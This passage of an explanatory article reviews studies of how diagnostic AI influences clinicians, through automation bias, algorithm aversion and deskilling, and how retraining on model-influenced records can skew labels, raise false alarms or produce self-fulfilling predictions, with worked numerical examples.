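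In most of these studies, the researchers chose the errors themselves. A skewed model's errors may be harder to spot, because it tends to suggest a common condition that fits the symptoms fairly well. But clinicians also make that kind of mistake without software. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, were able to separate mistakes made after seeing an AI's suggestion from those made without seeing it. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions on screen only in those randomly assigned to have assistance. This let the researchers check how often doctors agreed with a wrong suggestion they had never seen.

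Doctors' first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong suggestion in 55.8% of the consultations where they could see it, and in 38.8% of those where they couldn't. At face value, seeing the suggestion added 17 percentage points, and about two thirds of the matching errors would have happened anyway. But with so few doctors, the difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.89 to 5.19).

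Across all consultations, the assistant did more good than harm. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. The gain was smaller and inconclusive for the first diagnosis alone, at 57.0% against 47.8%. The doctors without the assistant weren't allowed to look anything up, which makes the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a normal clinic. One of the listed affiliations is Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

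### When software marks one finding

A suggestion can also cause clinicians to miss a condition that the software never mentions. People are prone to this even without AI. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, describes a test in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists trying to rule out malignant melanoma missed signs of iron toxicity from a metallic object. It also describes a patient with diagnosed tuberculosis who died of lymphoma. The lymphoma went undiagnosed, possibly because the cancer cells looked like tuberculosis in the biopsy.

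Software that draws boxes around suspicious areas might worsen this problem by directing attention, or reduce it by prompting a second look. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, recorded where three radiologists looked on 180 chest X-rays, with and without boxes that supposedly came from AI. When a box correctly marked a nodule or mass, the radiologists found it 1.3 seconds sooner. They then kept looking and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lung area than without boxes.

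In contrast, an earlier mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, which Matsumoto and colleagues cite, found that readers with AI support looked at lesions for longer and at less of the breast, but were more accurate. So far, eye-tracking studies don't show that boxes generally narrow a reader's search, or that a narrower search always leads to more misses.

The three radiologists also differed widely, which the average does not show. Twelve of the X-rays showed a nodule or mass but had no box anywhere, as if the software had found nothing. One radiologist recognised 8 of these as abnormal in the session without boxes, but only 2 in the session where other X-rays had them. The other two did slightly better in the session with boxes, from 7 to 8 and from 5 to 7. On 12 clear X-rays that were given a misplaced box, the first radiologist was right 7 times without the boxes and only twice with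 them. This radiologist's answers matched the boxes on 94.6% of all the images, compared with 71.4% and 77.4% for the others.

Twelve images per group is very few. Practice could also have affected the results, because every radiologist saw the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. Still, the results fit automation bias, including a tendency to treat a missing box as evidence that the lungs are clear. The experiment couldn't show whether boxes on the lungs distract radiologists from the rest of the image, because they were told to assess only the lung fields and nobody counted missed findings elsewhere, such as a broken rib or an enlarged heart.

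A study of capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a tiny camera that photographs the small bowel, gives a more complete count of what readers find. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, readers without AI missed 211 of 1,550 lesions, and readers with AI missed 18. Detection improved for all eight types of lesion. The share of angioectasias (abnormal small blood vessels that can bleed) that readers found rose from 60.9% to 96.7%.

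However, readers with AI recorded no lesions that the software hadn't marked. This did little harm here because the software marked nearly every lesion. But the study gives little reason to think that readers would have found a ninth type of lesion if the software had been unable to recognise it.

Other work suggests that AI marks on a scan can counteract a narrow search. "Satisfaction of search" is radiologists' term for the tendency to stop looking after finding one abnormality. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, a 2026 study of CT scans, tested how well radiologists found colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. When they marked only the spots they thought were cancer, AI support helped them find more without reducing specificity (the share of negatives they correctly identified). The researchers think the AI's marks offset satisfaction of search, although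 another measure of accuracy was similar with and without AI. The extra finds were all of the kind the software was designed to detect, so the study doesn't show that the AI's marks would help radiologists notice a different disease.

Kunar (2022) explains in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that people searching images miss a high proportion of targets that rarely appear. In her experiments, people missed fewer targets, with no increase in false alarms, when they searched the image themselves before seeing the computer's marks. When they could choose whether to see the marks, they seldom asked for them.

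### Clinicians who reject the advice

That low uptake fits a large body of research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The main objection to the feedback loop is therefore that a skewed model has little effect on what clinicians record if they override most of its suggestions.

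Language models have also had little effect in some trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 physicians access to GPT-4 and the rest only conventional resources. Access didn't significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, even though the model performed well by itself. Physicians who ignore a good model would presumably also ignore one skewed toward over-represented diagnoses.

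Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, examined how radiologists combine an AI prediction with what they already know. The predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, but background information about the patient did. The researchers found that radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own reading.

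The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before the X-ray. The radiologist sees a cloudy patch that multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 31%. The software detects the same patch and also multiplies the odds by 4. If both rely on that patch alone, the software adds no evidence and the probability is still 31%. A radiologist who treats the software's prediction as independent evidence multiplies the original odds by 16 and arrives at 64%. If the radiologist also underweights the prediction, doubling the odds instead of multiplying them by 4, the result is 47%, which is still too high.

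Diagnostic models trained on clinicians' records are a particularly poor source of independent confirmation. If doctors at a hospital tend to mistake meningitis for malaria, a model trained on their records will tend to agree with them. A doctor who treats this agreement as a second opinion will be more confident in the wrong diagnosis and may see less need for a lumbar puncture. Underweighting the model's suggestion reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study read images and didn't order further tests, so the effect on testing is an inference from the study's findings.

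Clinicians may also be more sceptical of software than of each other. In many breast screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI with a human as the first reader. When the first reader was wrong, the second reader's odds of making the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

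A high override rate doesn't necessarily protect patients, because clinicians may reject helpful suggestions and accept harmful ones. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes how frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to ignore important alerts. In the meningitis example, doctors who followed none of the model's advice would find 60 cases, as before. If they rejected meningitis because it seemed unlikely and accepted malaria because it seemed plausible, they would follow 20 harmful suggestions and none of the 10 helpful ones, and would find only 40 cases. They would have overridden a third of the advice that conflicted with their own judgement, but found fewer cases than if they had followed all of it.

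In Jabbour and colleagues' study, biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy by much more than good advice improved it, so aversion to AI doesn't fully protect them. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists may have responded differently partly because their task was different. A review of 52 clinical studies, which Medical Economics also cites, found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone, so they seem to have misjudged both when to trust it and when to distrust it.

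### Advice about rare diseases

If clinicians follow suggestions toward common conditions, they might also follow suggestions toward rare ones, and a model could then correct the skew in the records. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* with RaDaR, a publicly downloadable language model. They had deliberately over-represented rare diseases in its training, using 49,170 published cases and 104,666 artificial ones.

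In January 2026 the researchers recruited 84 physicians in neurology, internal medicine and paediatrics from 28 Chinese hospitals and randomly assigned them to two groups. Each physician diagnosed five cases drawn from a pool of 50, first without help and then with it. For help, one group could search the internet but not use any language model, while the other could use both the internet and RaDaR. The results cover the 76 physicians who completed the trial.

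| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who completed the trial | 40 | 36 |
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Wrong answers given with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |
| Average time per case | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points compared with an internet search, and took almost no extra time. The benefit did not clearly differ between more and less experienced physicians. This is strong evidence that a model can help physicians recognise rare diseases in written cases, and that physicians do not always resist advice.

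The RaDaR group made fewer errors than the internet group but was more often highly confident in a wrong answer. The internet group gave 144 wrong answers in 200 cases, 39 of them with high confidence (about 20% of all cases). The RaDaR group gave 91 wrong answers in 180 cases, 60 of them with high confidence (33%). A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may record it without ordering the further test or specialist referral that an unsure doctor might. The trial ended with the physicians' answers, so it couldn't measure any effect on testing or referral, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues list among the outcomes that still need study.

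Every patient had a rare disease, as in the earlier tests of rare-disease models, so the trial couldn't measure false diagnoses of rare diseases or missed common conditions. The physicians also knew the study was about rare diseases, which would have made them more willing to consider one.

The researchers also ran RaDaR on the past records of 113 patients with rare diseases at two hospitals, adding one visit at a time. In 61% of cases, the correct disease appeared on its list of up to ten suggestions before a doctor had documented any suspicion of it. The average potential lead was 1.9 months. No doctor saw these lists, and a list with the correct disease could also include up to nine wrong ones. Whether patients would have been diagnosed sooner depends on how doctors would have chosen among the suggestions.

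### Tests and records in real clinics

Nearly all of these experiments end when the clinician names a diagnosis. For the feedback loop to occur, the clinician must also skip a test that would have revealed the other condition, and the patient's record must list the wrong diagnosis or omit the right one. Written cases usually supply all the test results in advance, and the Spanish doctors' simulated patients couldn't have blood tests or scans. These experiments can therefore show that clinicians change their diagnoses, but not that they stop testing for other conditions.

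*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined both tests and records in a randomised trial in real clinics. The trial tested PreA, a chatbot that assisted with consultations when patients moved from primary to specialist care. To check whether doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who didn't. It did little better than guessing. The researchers then compared history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering and treatment plans separately, and found no significant difference in any.

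The researchers consider this compelling evidence against direct copying. It is the best evidence that the experiments exaggerate what happens in practice, and it deserves weight because the doctors were responsible for real patients. But the trial didn't plant errors or use a model with a known skew. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly sensible, doctors could have agreed with them without changing their notes. Comparing whole notes might also miss a small change in a rare diagnosis. If the chatbot led doctors to miss meningitis in one patient out of 500, the notes of the other 499 would look the same.

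In ScreenTrustCAD, a real-world breast screening trial summarised in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI replaced the second of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. The number of cancers found stayed about the same (1.02 times the number with two radiologists), but 38% more cases went to arbitration, where readers settle disagreements. Such programmes look only for breast cancer, so the result can't show whether more diagnoses of one condition come at the expense of another.

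A hospital that counts only the condition its software targets will also miss changes in other diagnoses. For example, software might read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and flag patients who may have weak heart function. Their doctors then order an ultrasound scan of the heart. Weak heart function and COPD can both make people breathless, so a change in how often doctors diagnose one might affect how often they diagnose the other. In a hypothetical health system with 10,000 breathless patients, each has at most one of the two diagnoses on record.

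| Recorded diagnosis | Before the software | After: new cases found | After: diagnoses replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak heart function | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| COPD | 400 | 400 | 350 |
| Neither | 9,450 | 9,400 | 9,450 |

Heart diagnoses rise by 50 in both versions. In the first, the 50 patients previously had neither diagnosis. In the second, they would otherwise have been diagnosed with COPD. Even this could be an improvement if they never had COPD. But some patients have both conditions, and a doctor who has already explained the symptoms with a heart diagnosis may not order the breathing test that would reveal COPD. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to count COPD diagnoses too, and give some patients the breathing test regardless of what the software flagged.

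Software that writes notes or suggests billing codes can change the records without influencing the doctor's judgement. The 2025 hospital survey found that such tools are already common in the United States. A coding tool that spots one condition better than another can skew the counts even if every code it adds is correct, just as human coders do when they search charts for conditions that raise payments. A hospital that checked only whether the new codes were accurate would miss this skew.

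The format of a report can have a similar effect. In radiology, some software fills in a structured report for the radiologist to check. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) cites concerns that rigid templates may fail to capture complex or atypical findings and that filling them in can distract from the image. It also cites anecdotal evidence that prefilled reports improve quality and efficiency. A radiologist who finds no suitable field for an unusual abnormality might leave it out or choose the nearest common term. The patient could still receive the right care if the radiologist spoke to the treating doctor, but a model trained on the reports would learn from the common term.

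Long-term use of AI may also reduce how much clinicians notice without it. Medical Economics describes signs of deskilling, the loss of proficiency through reliance on AI, among endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies. Deskilling would gradually make clinicians less able to correct the model's mistakes by overriding it. In the meningitis example, doctors who could once recognise 60 patients alone might recognise only 50 after several years of relying on the model, and so would have fewer correct judgements with which to overrule it.

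In real clinics, researchers have observed AI taking over part of mammogram reading with no drop in cancers detected, endoscopists becoming less proficient, and a chatbot making no detectable difference to doctors' diagnoses or test orders. The strong evidence that clinicians adopt wrong suggestions comes from experiments with written cases and selected images. None of these trials traced a skewed suggestion to a skipped test and a missing diagnosis in a patient's record, so that part of the link is still an inference.

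## What happens when a model is retrained on diagnoses it influenced

When a developer retrains a deployed model on recent records, some of the diagnoses in them will be model-influenced labels, which the model helped to produce. If the model leads doctors to miss a condition, the next version will have fewer examples of that condition to learn from. Whether the number of examples keeps falling with each update depends on what the model reports, how clinicians respond and which patients they test.

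### A skew that stops growing

The numbers in this illustration are made up. Every year a clinic sees 100 new patients, 70 with condition A and 30 with condition B. Ten of the B patients are unmistakable, and the other 20 look like A patients. Clinicians working alone recognise 8 of those 20 and never mistake A for B, so they record 18 cases of B.

A model trained on these records recognises the ten obvious cases but can't tell the other 90 patients apart. The records list 8 of those 90 as B, so the model gives each of the 90 a 9% probability of B. If it reports only the top-ranked diagnosis, it reports A for all 90.

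Suppose clinicians follow the model for half of these patients and use their own judgement for the rest. Among the 20 B patients who look like A, they accept the model's wrong answer for 10 and recognise B in 4 of the other 10, so recorded cases of B fall from 18 to 14.

The developer then retrains the model on the new records, which list only 4 of the 90 as B. The model's probability of B drops to 4%, but A was already the top-ranked diagnosis, so clinicians get the same advice and record 14 cases again, however often the developer retrains. Even perfect labels wouldn't have prevented the loss, because only 20 of the 90 (22%) have B and A would still rank first.

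For the skew to keep growing, something else has to change each year, such as the clinicians' own skill:

recorded cases of B = 10 + 20 × (share of patients for whom clinicians ignore the model) × (clinicians' own recognition rate)

Suppose clinicians get worse at recognising B as they see fewer diagnosed cases, and their recognition rate falls to the rate in the latest records. After the first year that rate is 4 in 20, or 20%, so the next year they record 10 + 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 12 cases. The year after that they record 11, and the count approaches 10. Growing trust in the model would have a similar effect. Clinicians whose skill stayed the same would record 12 cases if they followed the model for three quarters of the look-alike patients, and 10 if they always followed it.

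A third possibility is a model that samples, picking each diagnosis at random in proportion to its probability. It would suggest B for 8 of the 90 look-alike patients. Clinicians follow it for half of the 90, which adds about 4 cases of B to the 4 they recognise themselves and the 10 obvious ones. The total is 18, the same as before the model was introduced. But the model's 4 picks are random, so only about 1 of those patients has B, and about 15 of the 18 recorded cases are correct.

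| Recorded cases of B (true number: 30) | Before the model | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked diagnosis only, clinicians' skill constant | 18 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Top-ranked diagnosis only, clinicians' skill sinks | 18 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Sampled diagnosis, clinicians' skill constant | 18 | 18 (15 correct) | 18 (15 correct) | 18 (15 correct) | 18 (15 correct) |

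A stable count can therefore hide new mistakes, and ordinary accuracy checks can mislead too. Before the clinic used the model, "A" agreed with the records for 82 of the 90 look-alike patients (91%). After a year of the model's advice, it agrees for 86 (96%). The model seems to have improved, although it is right about only 70 of the 90 (78%).

### Models that reproduce the recorded mix

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this kind of drift has a limit. In their example, a data set of photographs of women in healthcare has twice as many nurses as doctors, and the photographs don't show which is which. A model that always picks the most likely label marks every new photograph "nurse", so the next data set has an even larger share of nurses. A model that samples labels according to their predicted probabilities marks two thirds of the new photographs "nurse",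 and the mix stays the same.

They describe a training method as consistently calibrated if the mix of labels a model produces stays within some error δ of the mix in its training data, whatever that mix is. In each round, people label m new examples and the model labels k. Taori and Hashimoto proved that, over any number of rounds,

drift from people's original labels ≤ δ × (m + k) ÷ m

Once new data have largely replaced the old, each version of the model adds an error of up to δ and inherits a fraction q of the previous version's drift, where q is the share of labels that came from the model. The total drift is therefore at most δ × (1 + q + q² + …), which equals δ ÷ (1 − q). This limit is 2δ when the model supplies half of the new labels and 5δ when it supplies 80%.

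The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow as the data set does, that the mix of inputs stays the same, and that people go on labelling as they did before they had the model. The last assumption would fail if clinicians became less skilled. The limit is on drift from what people originally recorded, which may already be wrong. A perfectly stable loop trained on the malaria records would go on recording meningitis in 6% of patients instead of 10%.

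Two of their experiments show how much δ matters. In the first, half of the images showed dogs and nine other categories shared the rest. The collection started with 50,000 images and grew by 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. The share of images that the model labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. The model's overall accuracy improved because it had more data.

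The second used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds of retraining, that figure rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. For activities that more men than women did, the model increasingly overestimated the share of men.

The dog classifier stayed stable even though it also reported only its top choice. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to the tendency of networks that fit their training examples exactly to assign labels, among cases they can't distinguish, in roughly the same proportions as in the training data, much as if they were sampling. A diagnostic model might do the same, but the evidence comes from everyday photographs, so a developer would have to measure the model's own error δ to find out.

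### Conditions that nobody looks for

Sampling keeps the count steady in the clinic example because every patient gets some diagnosis. The result is very different if a condition enters the records only when someone looks for it. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this case by modelling it as draws from an urn of coloured balls.

An urn holds balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Every day a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. The officer finds no crime in the other neighbourhood that day because they don't patrol it.

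Even when crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to produce any long-run split of patrols between them, and chance in the early draws determines which split occurs. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second.

Crimes that residents report themselves reduce the problem, because they reach the data wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for the long-run split when the data combine both sources. With rates of 10% and 11%, it gives these results:

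| Weight on crimes that patrols discover | Weight on crimes that residents report | Patrols sent to the 10% neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 47.6% (its true share of crime) |
| 50% | 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 37.6% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The medical counterpart would be a hospital that divides a limited number of confirmatory tests between conditions A and B according to how many cases of each it has already confirmed. If tests for A come back positive slightly more often than tests for B, the hospital could end up hardly testing for B at all. Independent diagnoses, for example from patients who become so ill that the cause is obvious, would correspond to residents' reports, and even a modest number of them would prevent most of the distortion.

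Adam and colleagues pointed out in their 2020 study that the urn doesn't apply directly to models like theirs, which use each patient's findings as well as past totals. A patient with obvious signs of B would probably be tested for it even if the records made it look rare. The urn fits best when patients look alike and a hospital rations tests by past counts.

These calculations also all treat every patient as new, but hospitals see many of the same people again. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that when a patient's records are in the training data, the model's predictions for that patient shift toward the state of health shown in those records. If those records contain a wrong diagnosis, retraining could make the model more likely to repeat it at the patient's next visit, even if the overall frequency of each diagnosis hasn't changed.

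### False alarms that become labels

In 2020, Adam and colleagues tested the feedback loop on 31,269 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital data set. Their models predicted death from 47 variables gathered mainly in the first 48 hours. About 10% of the patients died.

The researchers simulated a scenario in which patients whom the model wrongly predicted would die received palliative care and died as a result. The current model made predictions for each new batch of patients. If it predicted death for a patient who had survived, the researchers changed that patient's label to "died" with a probability equal to the clinicians' trust in the model. All other labels stayed correct. They then updated the model on the new labels, chose a new alarm threshold and repeated the process. Finally, they tested each version of the model against the true outcomes of patients whose labels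 they had never changed.

When clinicians trusted the model completely, its false positive rate kept rising with successive updates. In one experiment with logistic regression, the rate rose from 20% while the AUC stayed about the same. This can happen because AUC, unlike the false positive rate, doesn't depend on the classification threshold.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 900 survive, and a model always ranks the patients in the same order. At a false positive rate of 20%, the model raises false alarms for 180 survivors, and all 180 enter the records as deaths. The developer then resets the threshold so that the model again flags 20% of the recorded survivors, which is now 144 of 720. The lower threshold adds these 144 to the 180 the model already flagged, so it now raises false alarms for 324 of the 900 true survivors, or 36%. After another round the figure is 49%, although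 the developer's check shows 20% each time.

This illustration uses only the newest batch to set the threshold. Adam and colleagues included the original, correctly labelled data, which slowed the rise. Models refitted only on recent data deteriorated faster than models refitted on all the data. With the loop present, refitting on the past year alone was one of the worst options, although earlier work had recommended it so that models could adapt quickly to changes in hospital practice.

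Updating a model could even be worse than leaving it unchanged. The researchers compared a random forest they updated every year with one they trained only on data up to 1997. The updated model did much better without the feedback loop but worse with it.

### Clinicians' trust and early detection

The false positive rate rose more slowly when clinicians accepted 50% to 90% of the model's predictions instead of all of them. Changing the clinicians' own false positive rate from 1% to 20% made little difference, and the model's starting rate mattered much more.

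The researchers also made clinicians' trust depend on the model's performance, setting trust to 1 minus the model's false positive rate on the original training data. This slowed the deterioration of a boosting model but not of a random forest. The random forest's threshold rose quickly during the updates, so it raised fewer false alarms on patients in the original data, and clinicians' trust increased even as the model got worse on new patients. A hospital that judges an updated model on an old test set could be falsely reassured in the same way.

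Adam and colleagues proposed testing for the loop by checking whether the model predicts a larger share of recorded deaths than it did before the hospital started using it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model predicted 70 of those deaths. If 180 false alarms also become recorded deaths, the model has predicted 250 of 280 deaths, and its apparent sensitivity rises from 70% to 89%.

How soon this test detected the loop, and how much harm had occurred by then, depended on the amount of original training data:

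| Starting false positive rate | Patients in the original training data | New patients needed to detect the loop | False positive rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 40 | 25.4% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 440 | 5.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 26.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 45.6% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 19.2% |

With 1,000 original patients, the test gave a warning before the false positive rate had risen noticeably, but with only 100, the rate had at least doubled by the time the warning came. For diagnoses, though, the result would be ambiguous, because the share of recorded cases that the model predicted also rises when a good model helps doctors find real cases they would have missed.

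### Leaving out suspect records

The researchers then tried leaving patients with suspect labels out of the updates. Removing everyone for whom the model had predicted death worked best, and came close to the ideal of removing only the false labels. Removing recorded deaths at random until the death rate returned to its earlier level worked nearly as well. Removing the deaths the model had been least sure about worked worse than removing deaths at random.

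Part of this success may be specific to the data, because removing every predicted death improved the AUC even without a feedback loop. The method would also work poorly for competing diagnoses. In the clinic example, the model reports A for 90 of the 100 patients. A developer who removed all 90 would retrain the model on only the ten obvious cases of B.

### From deaths to diagnoses

Applying findings about predicted deaths to competing diagnoses is an inference. A false alarm for death resembles a false diagnosis of malaria in a patient with meningitis because both create a label that the model later learns from. In the malaria example, if the false positive rate for malaria rises, sensitivity for meningitis falls by the same amount. But Adam and colleagues simulated only one kind of error, always in the same direction, and described their study as a worst-case analysis.

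Some of its assumptions would have effects that are hard to miss in a real hospital. With a death rate of 10%, a false positive rate of 20% and complete trust, recorded deaths would rise from 10% to 28% of patients after one round, and someone would surely investigate. A shift in diagnoses from meningitis to malaria would be harder to notice, because nobody knows how many cases of each to expect.

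Even under these assumptions, the models don't always keep getting worse. On simple artificial data, they got worse at first and then recovered, because enough correctly labelled examples had accumulated to outweigh the wrong ones.

### Why the wrong labels are hard to find

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined which developer choices make the problem worse. They used the intensive care data again, along with income and credit risk data, and in most experiments assumed that every false alarm became a positive label.

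On the intensive care data, the threshold with the best initial score on a common measure of accuracy produced a false positive rate of 19%. A more cautious threshold, with a false positive rate of 9%, scored slightly lower at first but led to a better model after several years of updates.

When the false positive rate started at 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it could fit the wrong labels more closely. Without the feedback loop, the network outperformed logistic regression once it had enough data. Dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques that keep networks from fitting their training data too closely, substantially reduced the deterioration. When the false positive rate started at 10%, model size made no clear difference.

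Frequent updates did no more harm than occasional ones if the developer kept all the old data. If a developer has 10,000 correctly labelled patients and adds 1,000 new ones, 10% of them wrongly labelled, fewer than 1% of all the labels are wrong. If the developer keeps only the newest records, 10% will eventually be wrong. When the researchers discarded old data, frequent updates were significantly worse than occasional ones.

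On the income data, several methods for finding wrong labels all detected randomly placed errors better than chance, but errors from the loop were harder to find. On the credit data, no method found the loop's errors better than chance. This makes sense because a random error stands out from similar cases, whereas a model-influenced error falls on a patient the model already rated as a likely positive case. Retraining on that error then increases the model's confidence in it.

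More encouragingly for hospitals, a model with a 20% false positive rate whose errors clinicians corrected half the time held up better than a model with a 10% rate whose errors they never corrected. Both produced about the same number of wrong labels at the start. But raising a threshold to lower the false positive rate removes only borderline errors, while clinicians in the simulation also corrected confident ones. Real clinicians may not, since a confident wrong suggestion is presumably harder to reject.

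### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

A correct prediction can also spoil the next model's training data if doctors act on it. Researchers call such a model a victim of its own success. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the drop. The records then show a patient who had the warning signs but whose blood pressure never fell, so the model appears to have been wrong.

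Suppose 60 of every 100 patients with a certain set of findings would go into shock, treatment prevents half of these cases, and doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 40%. In the first year the model predicts 60%, doctors treat all 100 patients, and 30 go into shock. A model retrained on that year alone predicts 30%. Doctors then stop treating these patients, 60 go into shock, and the next model predicts 60% again. The prediction keeps alternating between 60% and 30%, and every second year 30 patients go into shock whom treatment would have protected. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* shows more generally that replacing a score that already guides treatment produces miscalibrated predictions.

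Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this loop with intensive care records from Boston and New York. They split the data into ten periods, trained a model to predict death in one period, and assumed that doctors used it in the next. For a set share of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, they changed the label to "survived", as if its warning had saved the patient. They then retrained the model and moved to the next period.

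The lowest share they tried was 5%. After one retraining, AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. The researchers kept sensitivity at 90%, so the retrained model raised more false alarms. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds. The study appeared in a medical journal in 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports that it covered 130,000 admissions and that models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after a single retraining.

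The damage is surprisingly large for so few saved patients, and they may not account for all of it. The simulation also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients predicted to survive, so it changed the outcome to death for 1% of those correctly predicted to survive. Among 1,000 patients with a 10% death rate, that would add about 4 deaths, roughly as many as the 5% setting removes. Deaths among patients who looked healthy are particularly disruptive because the threshold has to drop a long way for the model to catch them.

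A model can also affect other models that use the same data. When Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that helped prevent kidney injury, a new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because some of the patients the first model protected would otherwise have died. Leaving out patients whose care a prediction had changed, or marking them in the data, only partly solved these problems. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, says the results don't mean predictive models are unreliable, only that they need regular maintenance.

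### An estimate from a real hospital

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) later estimated the effect for CHARTwatch, a model in use at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Since 2020, CHARTwatch has warned doctors there when patients on medical wards are likely to deteriorate. The Toronto team surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. The clinicians had already expected 36 of the deteriorations, agreed with another 30 alerts and disagreed with 34.

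The researchers used these observations to choose realistic settings for simulated retraining. In the setting closest to the observations, they assumed that alerts prevented about 10% of the bad outcomes that the model had correctly predicted. Each retraining then changed the AUC by less than 2%, although the effect added up over time.

This is much milder than the loss in Vaid and colleagues' simulation, even though the assumed share of prevented outcomes was higher. This result is probably the better guide to what a single hospital should expect, because it is based on what clinicians did after real alerts. But the retraining was still simulated, and the study covered only one model and one kind of outcome.

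### Can this happen to a diagnosis?

Vaid and colleagues use the term "label inversion" for a change in a recorded outcome caused by a model. They state that diagnostic models are immune to it because treatment can't alter what was wrong with a patient at the time of the diagnosis. If so, the loop in which successful prevention removes the evidence that a prediction was right matters for models that predict death or shock, but not for models that diagnose malaria or meningitis.

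A model's output does not change which disease a patient has, but it can change the recorded diagnosis, which the next model learns from. Successful treatment therefore does not invert a diagnostic model's training labels, but a mistaken diagnosis can. A later test can still reveal the mistake, whereas no test can show whether a treated patient would have died without treatment.

### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

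Challen and colleagues illustrate a self-fulfilling prediction with hypothetical cancer patients who receive palliative care because a system expects them to die. Balcarcel and colleagues describe another example, involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model estimates a 9% chance of survival for a patient with failing lungs and a past stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance, so it excludes patients like this one, and they die. The retrained model estimates their chance at zero. By then, better ECMO technology might have saved some of them, but the data include no such patients who received ECMO.

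van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, showed that this can happen after a single deployment, with no retraining. They define a prediction as self-fulfilling if the model's AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and as harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. Both can be true at once.

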